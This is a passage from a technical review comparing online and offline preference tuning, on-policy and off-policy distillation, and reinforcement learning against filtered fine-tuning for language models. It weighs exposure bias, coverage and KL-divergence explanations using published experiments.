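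Online tuning usually works better than offline tuning, which Swamy and colleagues find puzzling. The reward model learned about people's preferences from the same pairs, and a fresh sample contains no human judgement. Processing a dataset can lose information about its source but can't create any, a basic result of information theory called the data processing inequality. Using a reward model should therefore be useless at best. Exposure bias is one possible explanation, since only online tuning trains the model on prefixes it generated itself. But the model can't delete tokens, which weakens the usual argument that this training teaches it to recover from its mistakes.

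### Two ways to fit the same preferences

Both methods normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A separate reward model outputs r directly. DPO, a widely used offline method, needs no such model. It defines an implicit reward through the language model's own probabilities,

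$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and adjusts θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Here π_ref is the model before tuning, and a smaller β lets tuning move further away from it.

Suppose the reference model names Australia's capital as "Canberra" 60% of the time, "Sydney" 30% and "Melbourne" 10%, and people preferred "Canberra" to "Sydney". Before tuning, both answers have an implicit reward of zero, so the recorded preference has a probability of 0.5. If tuning changes the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, then with β = 1 the rewards differ by log 4 and the preference's probability rises to 0.8.

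Online DPO keeps this loss but replaces the pairs. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the separate reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become the new pair.

### Why the detour should change nothing

Swamy and colleagues prove that in an idealised case both routes lead to the same policy. Leave out the reference model and set β to 1, so that the implicit reward of an answer is log π(y | x). Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of functions that the separate reward model can represent. The theorem assumes that

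$$\mathcal{R}=\{\log\pi(y\mid x):\pi\in\Pi\},$$

so every available policy has a matching reward function and the reverse. It also assumes that both methods find the exact optimum. If r̂ is the function in $\mathcal{R}$ that best fits the preferences, and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, then

$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\Big)=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]+\mathcal{H}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

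The left side is offline fitting, and the right side is reinforcement learning on the learned reward. Both fits maximise the same quantity over the same set, so the best reward function is the logarithm of the best policy, r̂ = log π̂. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then targets the policy proportional to exp(r̂), which is π̂. A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference model, provided Π contains the policies that would fit the preferences best without any restriction. Neither theorem requires a large or varied dataset.

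A third result concerns self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains on example answers instead of preferences. SPIN treats the example as the better answer and the model's own sample as the worse one. With a linear loss in place of the usual logistic one, the expected gradient is

$$g_{\mathrm{SPIN}}=g_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The added term is a policy gradient with a constant reward, like the one Choshen and colleagues tested in translation. Its expected value is zero, so linear SPIN makes the same update as SFT on average, although half of its training text comes from the model. The term still adds noise to individual steps, and such noise was enough to sharpen the translation model. The theorem also doesn't cover the logistic loss, which weights some samples more than others. Even so, it shows that a model can train on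 its own samples and learn nothing from them if nothing distinguishes one sample from another.

### A six-point gap in summarisation

To test the equivalence, Swamy and colleagues trained the open Pythia language models to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. All runs started from the same SFT model and used about 93,000 human preferences. The reward model was the SFT model with one extra layer, trained on the same preferences. Online and offline tuning used the same DPO loss, optimiser and settings. For the online runs, the starting policy generated 25 summaries per prompt. GPT-4o compared the tuned models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 test prompts. The table gives the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4o preferred, averaged over three training runs.

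| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When both started from the SFT model and used the same number of updates, online tuning beat offline tuning by about six points at both model sizes. In the smaller model, a second offline pass added 2.5 points, while an online pass instead added 9.6. With 600 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points, so the six-point gap is probably real, but some of the smaller differences may not be.

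The online runs collected their samples only once, before training, so they again didn't need a continual supply of fresh rollouts. Besides the source of the text, they also differed from the offline runs in how the pairs were chosen. A reward model, rather than people, picked the best and worst of 25 summaries, which probably differ in quality more clearly than two summaries that someone happened to compare.

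The theorem's assumption of exact optimisation evidently failed. Swamy and colleagues also scored the models on the objective both methods are supposed to optimise, which combines fit to the preferences with closeness to the reference model. An online pass improved the offline model's score, so offline DPO had not found the best available policy. They argue that optimisation is equally imperfect online and offline, and so is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two methods train on different text, and the same optimiser could easily do better on one than on the other.

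### Rival explanations and the tests against them

In a refined version of the optimisation argument, redundant samples make the search easier, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has a single solution. If so, more samples should help more. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in online training, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. This is evidence against the idea, unless the original prompts had already provided most of the benefit.

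Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data, since the human preferences compared summaries from many different systems. To test this, the group built a narrower dataset in which the 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote both summaries for each prompt and GPT-4o picked the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%. Online DPO reached 58.8% when started from the SFT model and 65.2% when started from the offline DPO model. An online pass after offline DPO therefore still helped with the narrower data, though this experiment had no second offline pass for comparison.

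The offline pairs now consisted of the model's own summaries, and the gap between the two runs that started from SFT fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is within sampling error. This is relevant to exposure bias because it is what one would expect if much of the online advantage came from training on the model's own text. Swamy and colleagues consider the small gap unsurprising because online tuning from the SFT model now only relabels that model's samples. In saying so, they seem to concede that the source of the text matters. The comparison with the first experiment is confounded, however, because GPT-4o replaced the human judges and also did the final scoring.

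Another hypothesis is that separate reward models generalise better than the implicit reward in DPO, and the tests supported this premise. On unseen preferences, the smaller separate reward model had a validation likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for an implicit reward without a reference model and 0.526 for DPO's. The order was the same for the larger models. These likelihoods depend on each model's confidence as well as its ranking ability, and the separate reward model was trained at ten times the learning rate, but the order was also the same when each reward model was used to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries. Swamy and colleagues accept the difference but object that it needs explaining too, since all the models had the same starting point and data.

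They argued against the most direct explanation, that a model learns more from answers it would actually write, but didn't test it experimentally. They noted that the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained only on the old pairs. Given that reward model, unlimited computation could find the best policy without sampling from the model at all. This is correct, but a small model trained for one pass can't be accurate everywhere, and its training text affects where it becomes accurate. The data processing inequality limits how much information there is to learn, but it doesn't determine how well a particular training method uses that information.

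### Coverage of the answers a model may write

The best-developed argument for on-policy data concerns coverage, meaning which answers the preference data include. In the example above, the data compare only "Canberra" and "Sydney", and tuning moved their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1. The DPO loss depends only on how these two probabilities changed relative to each other. It would therefore be the same if tuning had moved them to 0.08 and 0.01 and given "Melbourne" the remaining 0.91, so the offline data don't rule out that result.

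The penalty for leaving the reference model would rule it out if training applied it to the model's own samples. This penalty is the reverse KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

which is 0.12 for the first outcome and 1.81 for the second. A model that answers "Melbourne" 91% of the time would reveal the problem in almost every sample.

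*The Importance of Online Data* (2024), which shares three authors with the paper by Swamy and colleagues, makes this precise by proving that methods like DPO need global coverage to reach the optimal policy. This means the data must cover essentially any answer a policy could write. For online reinforcement learning, coverage of policies close to the reference is enough. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the most capable models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the intuition that good answers missing from a fixed dataset receive no training signal, whereas an online method can find them by sampling. The reward model must still score those answers correctly, so online methods need some coverage too.

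*The Importance of Online Data* also proposes a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps the offline DPO loss and uses the model's own samples only to estimate the KL penalty. This is a useful control because the samples receive no reward for quality. Swamy and colleagues report that such a penalty does not completely close the gap to online tuning. They take this result, together with the good results of SimPO, an offline method without a reference model, as evidence that coverage is only part of the explanation.

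They also point out that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This is a weak objection to the coverage argument, which predicts that the same regulariser will work better on the model's own samples.

Coverage and exposure bias both involve text that the model generates but that is missing from its training data, though the mechanisms differ. In the example, each answer is a single word, so "Melbourne" can become the dominant answer without a mistake in the prefix or compounding errors. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) describes a related effect. Among the many policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards those closest in KL to the original model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. In both this account and the coverage account, the model's own samples help by limiting unwanted drift, not by teaching it to recover from errors.

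### Judging as an easier task than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that learning to judge text well is easier than learning to write it well. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to produce the right turn at every point. Computer scientists believe that many problems have this generation–verification gap, in which checking a solution takes much less work than finding one.

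DPO can't avoid the harder task, because its implicit reward is made of next-token probabilities. To choose the first token well, a policy must take account of every way the answer could continue. In the entropy-regularised setting of the theorem, the score of token a after prefix s is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a}\exp r(x,y).$$

A simple r can produce a complicated Q. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, training the reward model will produce a simple r, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline tuning searches all policies with the same limited data. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline tuning would give the same result as online tuning if it were restricted to the smaller set of policies, but the only convenient way they know to restrict it is to train a reward model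 first.

Their first evidence is that a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 6.9 billion at choosing the best of up to 25 summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion. Larger reward models brought no clear improvement for the smallest policy either. These results fit the idea that judging summaries is simple, but noisy human preferences could also have limited all the reward models equally.

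In two further experiments, Swamy and colleagues tried to remove the gap between judging and writing, which should also remove the advantage of online tuning. In one, the smaller model wrote two-word summaries and GPT-4o supplied the preferences. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and an online pass raised this only to 23.2%. The small gain fits their explanation, but it also fits the alternatives, because a two-word summary leaves almost no room for errors to compound and a dataset can cover short answers far more easily than long ones.

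The other experiment kept full-length summaries but replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary that the model doesn't see. Judging should be no easier than writing here, because a judge would need to know each reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, compared with 0.352 when followed by an online pass and 0.358 when followed by a second offline pass.

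This result is harder to explain if exposure bias is the main cause. The outputs were long enough for the original gap to appear, and the model trained on its own text, but its score did not improve. However, a reward model without access to the references will probably rank new summaries badly, so online tuning could have failed because its labels were poor. Those labels may also have hidden any benefit from training on prefixes the model wrote itself.

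The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough preferences to determine the policy directly. In the 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the data and report a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points, which is wider than the gap in the table above. They conclude that summarisation needs far more preferences than they had, so this prediction remains untested.

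### Replies about reward models and limited policies

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one part of this explanation, Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that implicit reward models rank answers less well because they must in effect learn to write them. They prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β), which is about 7 when δ/β = 2. A model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

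They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, an implicit reward model with one billion parameters ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but generated no valid routes.

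Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards are usually weaker because they depend on particular words. In a test where good answers agreed with a statement and bad ones disagreed, both kinds of reward model ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrased answers, the separate reward models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. On ordinary chat data, the separate models were also more accurate on new answers (75.2% against 64.6%), though they did worse when the subject changed to mathematics or code (62.1% against 72.0%). They acknowledge that a generation–verification gap may still explain why DPO produces worse policies than online tuning, but they reject it as an explanation for why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately.

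*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that rewards can be easier to learn. It analyses a task with two output tokens in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n preferences, the squared error of a suitable reward estimator shrinks like k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO loses the advantage of a simple reward because its first token must also reflect the value of what could follow. The difference disappears in the corresponding model with a single decision, as Swamy and colleagues would predict. The proof depends on linear models and an estimator designed for the task, but it provides a case in which the online advantage comes from needing less data, with no exposure bias involved.

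Online tuning doesn't always have the advantage. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited preference data, online tuning does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class is too limited to contain the best policy. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as online tuning. Small experiments with GPT-2 models were consistent with both predictions. In these experiments, they weakened a policy by freezing half of its layers, and a reward model by training only its last layers.

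They also show that training on the model's own samples can help even when policies and reward functions match one to one, as in the equivalence theorem. If the available policies don't include the optimal one and the available reward functions don't include the true one, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and reinforcement learning on a fixed reward model. Online training lets the limited policy fit the preferences best on the kind of text it actually produces. But this version of online DPO labels new pairs using the true preferences. Swamy and colleagues used labels from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so the result doesn't directly explain the gap they found.

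## Distillation with the student's or the teacher's prefixes

Online preference tuning changed both the text and the judgements of it, so it couldn't isolate the effect of training a model on its own prefixes. Distillation allows a cleaner test because a teacher can supply target probabilities after any prefix. Researchers can train one student on the teacher's text and another on its own text, with the same teacher providing the targets for both. If exposure bias limits the first student, the second should do better.

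Both kinds of training minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where ρ is the model that writes the text, π\* is the teacher, π_θ is the student and D measures how far apart their predictions are. In off-policy distillation, ρ is the teacher. This is teacher forcing with a full distribution as the target instead of a single token. In on-policy distillation, ρ is the student. The training program usually treats the student's text as fixed when it computes the update, so a token gets no credit for what it leads to later, as it would in reinforcement learning.

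### Forward and reverse KL

D is usually a KL divergence, which has two directions. With p for the teacher's next-token distribution and q for the student's,

$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_v q_v\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}.$$

Forward KL is large when the teacher gives a token high probability and the student gives it almost none. Reverse KL is large in the opposite case. Suppose after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.50, "the" 0.49 (as in "the city of Canberra") and "Sydney" 0.01. Two imperfect students compare as follows.

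| Student | "Canberra" | "the" | "Sydney" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Broad | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The broad student covers both good continuations, so it has the lower forward KL even though it names Sydney 30% of the time. The narrow student has the lower reverse KL because it rarely makes that mistake, but it assigns almost no probability to one of the good continuations.

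Reverse KL therefore tends to produce a sharper model. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, varied the divergence and the source of the text separately. They traced the low entropy of models trained by on-policy distillation to reverse KL rather than to training on the student's own text. They also found that forward and reverse KL give nearly the same update when the student is already close to the teacher, so the choice matters mainly when the student is far from the teacher.

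Most developers combine the teacher's prefixes with forward KL and the student's prefixes with reverse KL. Splitting the KL divergence between whole outputs into one term per token gives these two combinations. The other two are also possible, and comparing only the usual two can't show whether the prefixes or the divergence made the difference.

### The rise of on-policy distillation

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) gave exposure bias as their main motive and used a version of DAgger with the teacher as the expert. Their students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

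The summarisation and arithmetic experiments used forward KL for both on-policy and standard distillation, so the divergence can't explain the difference in their results. But in summarisation, standard distillation reused reference summaries the students had already trained on. Some of on-policy distillation's advantage may therefore come from training on new text, regardless of whether the student wrote it.

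Thinking Machines made a similar case for long reasoning. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after SFT on 400,000 solutions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation with reverse KL raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines extrapolated that SFT alone would have needed about two million solutions to reach that score, and 9 to 30 times the compute. However, QwQ-32B wrote the SFT solutions, while a Qwen3 model was the teacher in the on-policy stage, so the comparison changed the teacher as well as the prefixes and the divergence.

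Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on its own rollouts with guidance from more than ten specialised teachers. The laboratories usually justify this method on the grounds that a teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. This is a good reason to prefer distillation to reinforcement learning, but it is unrelated to exposure bias, because the teacher's feedback would be just as detailed on text the teacher wrote.

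On-policy distillation with reverse KL is nevertheless a kind of reinforcement learning with a reward for every token. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising reverse KL at a given prefix is a policy-gradient update in which the reward for each token v is log p_v − log q_v.

### Prefixes, divergence and learning rate varied separately

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the prefixes, the divergence and the learning rate independently. Their main students were Llama models with 1 billion parameters, taught by models with 8 billion. They repeated the main experiments with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three given numbers to reach a target.

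They first trained a separate teacher on each task so that it was clearly better than the student. They then trained each student for 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00005, with three runs of each combination.

The best average accuracy across the three tasks was 72% with the student's prefixes and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% with either source of prefixes and either learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The table shows accuracy on the medical task.

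| Divergence and learning rate | Student's prefixes | Teacher's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, lower rate | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Forward KL, higher rate | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Reverse KL, lower rate | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Reverse KL, higher rate | 59.3% | 46.0% |

An experiment with only reverse KL and the lower learning rate would have shown a 64-point advantage for the student's own prefixes over the teacher's. But with forward KL, the teacher's prefixes were slightly better.

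The forward-KL results are strong evidence that exposure bias wasn't the main limit on these students. The off-policy students never continued their own text in training, yet they did at least as well as the on-policy students in the test, where they had to continue it. Forward KL made the on-policy students' output largely incoherent early in training, and training on such poor text could have cancelled a benefit from practice. But when Piskorz and colleagues lowered the students' sampling temperature on the medical task from 1 to 0.5, the temperature used in testing, accuracy at the lower learning rate hardly changed (66.7% against 67.0%).

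The teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, however, which left errors little room to compound.

### Why reverse KL depends on the prefixes

The gradients explain why the two divergences behave so differently. If $z_v$ is the student's score for token v before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{forward}}{\partial z_v}=q_v-p_v,\qquad
\frac{\partial\,\text{reverse}}{\partial z_v}=q_v\Big[\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big].$$

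Training lowers a score when its derivative is positive and raises it when the derivative is negative. In the example, the narrow student gives "the" a probability of 0.01, while the teacher gives it 0.49. The upward push on its score is 0.48 under forward KL but only 0.045 under reverse KL. If the student gave "the" a probability of 0.0001, the push would be 0.49 under forward KL and 0.001 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore barely raises the scores of good tokens that the student almost never writes, and a stronger teacher's text is likely to contain many of them.

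Reverse KL acts most strongly on tokens with a high probability under the student and a very low one under the teacher. The broad student gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30. If the teacher gave it a probability of one in a million, the downward push would be 0.30 under forward KL and 2.7 under reverse KL, and the reverse KL push grows without limit as the teacher's probability falls. These corrections are most useful on prefixes that lead the student to make such mistakes, and those prefixes are more likely to occur in the student's own text. The corrections can also make training unstable at high learning rates.

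With forward KL, each derivative stays between −1 and 1. Piskorz and colleagues prove that a small change in the distribution of prefixes therefore causes only a proportionally small change in the average update, provided the scores aren't too sensitive to the parameters. They tested this on Countdown by drawing text from a blend of the two models,

$$\pi_\lambda(v)\propto\pi_\theta(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\,\pi^*(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}.$$

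This is the student at λ = 1 and the teacher at λ = −1. Values outside that range exaggerate the difference between them. With forward KL, accuracy stayed above 80% throughout. With reverse KL and the lower learning rate, accuracy was high on text close to the student's and fell on text close to the teacher's.

The large benefit from the student's prefixes in these experiments comes from avoiding a weakness of reverse KL. Ordinary teacher forcing minimises forward KL, which doesn't have this weakness, so the result does little to support the usual argument for refinement.

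### Forgetting and the learning rate

Researchers also credit on-policy training with preserving abilities that a model already has. *RL's Razor* attributes this to the tendency of on-policy reinforcement learning to keep the model close to the original. Thinking Machines found a related effect when training Qwen3-8B on company documents. Adding chat answers written by Qwen3-8B preserved its chat abilities better than adding answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's own answers supplied the targets as well as the prefixes, so the model was being trained to repeat its old behaviour.

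Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting on seven benchmarks unrelated to the training task, using the teacher's targets with both the student's and the teacher's prefixes. Average performance changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The choice of prefixes made much less difference than the learning rate. In a finer comparison of learning rates on Countdown, the students trained on the teacher's text nearly always forgot slightly less. The Qwen students at the higher rate forgot more when their training text was closer to their own.

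The learning rate also largely determined how many parameters changed. At the lower rate, 85% to 90% of parameters hardly moved, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher rate. Earlier researchers had also attributed such sparse updates to on-policy training. Many of the earlier comparisons were between SFT and reinforcement learning, which differ in much more than the prefixes. Reinforcement learning may still cause less forgetting, but these experiments suggest that self-written prefixes are not the reason.

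### Harder puzzles and longer answers

One result favoured the student's prefixes under both divergences. Piskorz and colleagues tested students trained on three-number Countdown puzzles on puzzles with four numbers. Students that had trained on text closer to their own were 10% to 15% more accurate. Harder puzzles probably lead to more failed attempts within an answer, so the result fits the exposure-bias explanation. But the student's text may also contain a wider range of attempts, which could help with new puzzles even if the student doesn't learn to recover from mistakes.

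This advantage didn't reliably last through later training. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best students were those that had trained on the teacher's text, although they solved almost none of the puzzles at the start. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed, including those trained on the teacher's prefixes.

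Piskorz and colleagues also ran a mathematics experiment in which the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens. Training on the student's prefixes with reverse KL gave the best score, 59.0%, up from 53.1% before training. They ran each condition only once and selected checkpoints using the test problems, so they treat the advantage as suggestive.

Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that the benefit depends on length. They also tested all four combinations of prefixes and divergence, training a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics with teachers of 4 and 8 billion. With everything else equal, using the student's prefixes raised average accuracy by 1.80 points. The gain was 3.55 points in runs that trained on up to 4,096 tokens of each answer, so it must have averaged close to zero in the other runs, which used only 128 tokens.

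The exposure-bias explanation predicts an effect that appears only in long outputs, and the divergence can't explain it here. However, all the runs used the same learning rate, and the result might change if each combination had its own best rate. The advantage also applies to an equal number of training steps, not equal computation. In the 128-token runs with reverse KL, training on the teacher's prefixes reached 38% to 40% on a mathematics benchmark with much less computation, because the program could reuse stored text and probabilities.

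*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) also controls for the divergence, but finds that the prefixes matter more. It trains students on only the beginning of each answer. With the student's text, forward and reverse KL both clearly improved on the starting model, and reverse KL worked better. With existing text from a dataset, reverse KL helped slightly, while forward KL often left the student worse than before. Stopping early may be especially harmful with dataset text, because the student learns to begin solutions in another model's style but doesn't practice finishing them.

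The largest gains come from a comparison that doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed language models to fewer than three bits per weight, then used teacher-forced distillation to restore their abilities. Three Qwen3 models recovered 86% of their original performance on questions that required no generated text, but only 27% on a mathematics benchmark with answers of about 400 tokens. The smallest model ended 70% of its mathematics answers in repetition.

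An on-policy stage cut that share to 17%. It also beat the same number of additional teacher-forced steps in all 16 comparisons, including one on mathematics where it scored 45.6% against 23.2%. The repetition looks much like the degeneration that Arora and colleagues observed in GPT-2, so exposure bias is a plausible cause. But the on-policy stage also switched from forward to reverse KL and added rewards for correct answers and working programs. Either change could have reduced the repetition, and the longer tasks were probably also harder.

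### When the teacher continues the student's text

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher's predictions are a good training signal after any prefix. An experiment by Piskorz and colleagues shows how much those predictions can depend on whether the student or the teacher wrote the prefix. They instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish. Most students learned to answer in Spanish, but a student trained on its own English text with reverse KL kept answering in English, probably because the teacher still gave English continuations substantial probability after an English prefix.

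That adaptability is a disadvantage when the prefix contains a mistake. Thinking Machines describe a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher could solve the problem by itself, and it gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong approach. But it did not give a low probability to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the student's reasoning, so its probabilities at that point did not help correct the mistake.

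*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem reversed exposure bias, because the teacher now has to continue unfamiliar text. Its main evidence is that the teacher consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. Any two models would show this gap on average, because the average difference in log probability on the student's own samples is the reverse KL, which can't be negative. The gap therefore doesn't show that the teacher's guidance is poor.

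Tests in which the teacher finishes the student's solutions are more informative. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters solved 73.8% of a set of mathematics problems alone, and a teacher with 4 billion solved 85.8%. The teacher was less accurate when it took over later in the student's solution. Some decline is inevitable, because a teacher that takes over at the very end cannot change the student's answer. But *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's accuracy dropped rapidly towards the student's, which suggests that the teacher often failed to correct the student's mistakes.

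The same paper limited on-policy distillation with reverse KL to part of each answer. Training on the first 30% of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30% helped very little. This counts against the claim that on-policy distillation teaches recovery, since the last tokens follow the most text written by the student. Most of the benefit seems to come from better decisions near the start. A teacher that gives better guidance at late positions might still teach recovery.

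One remedy is to let the student make a mistake and then have the teacher continue from the last good step. Wang and colleagues add this continuation after the mistake as a correction, which improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) found a similar advantage in mixing student and teacher text when training agents. Histories of the student's own earlier actions generally helped when the teacher wrote the text of the current action, but hurt when the student wrote that too.

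The student's text also doesn't have to be recent. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) found that, over longer training, rollouts from the initial student worked better than those from the current one. Training on current rollouts also improved predictions on the old prefixes, where the average divergence from the teacher fell from 0.774 to 0.448 in 40 steps. What a student learns on one set of prefixes evidently carries over to others, which may help explain why the source of the prefixes often matters little.

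Even training only on the teacher's text can reduce a student's exposure bias. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* compares ordinary forward-KL distillation with a mixed loss that also rewards the exact token the teacher wrote. The mixed loss made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text but more closely on its own. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, the mixed loss beat on-policy distillation by an average of 1.43% using about a tenth of the training compute.

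## Reinforcement learning and filtered fine-tuning with the same answer checker

On-policy distillation needs a teacher. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer, so a model can learn from its own attempts without a teacher. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that pass the check. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps those attempts and trains the model on them by teacher forcing. Both methods use text the model wrote, so if exposure bias explained most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, the performance gap between them should be small.

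### What each method does with a wrong answer

In a group of G answers to one question, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gives every token of answer i, whose reward is $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

With rewards of 1 and 0 and two right answers out of eight, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single right answer would get +2.65, so rare successes get more weight. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

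Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and trains the model on the right ones with equal weight. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, if the model draws new samples for every update. Some of the answers that pass contain a mistake followed by a correction, so the method can also teach the model to recover from mistakes.

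### A ten-point gap on a counting task

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, three times with each method, using the same questions and the same checker for both. In one question, the model has to take the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and give the lower of the two middle values, which is 652.

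The main comparison used 73 questions that the base model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. For filtered fine-tuning, the base model wrote 192 answers to each question before training began. GRPO drew 64 new answers from the current model at each of 300 steps. The table gives accuracy on 300 new questions, first when the model always picks the most probable token and then when it samples.

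| Training | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 66.9% | 51.2% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% |

Filtered fine-tuning's settings were tuned in a 27-run search, while GRPO used one published recipe. GRPO drew more samples on these questions, but it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other question sets where both methods drew the same number.

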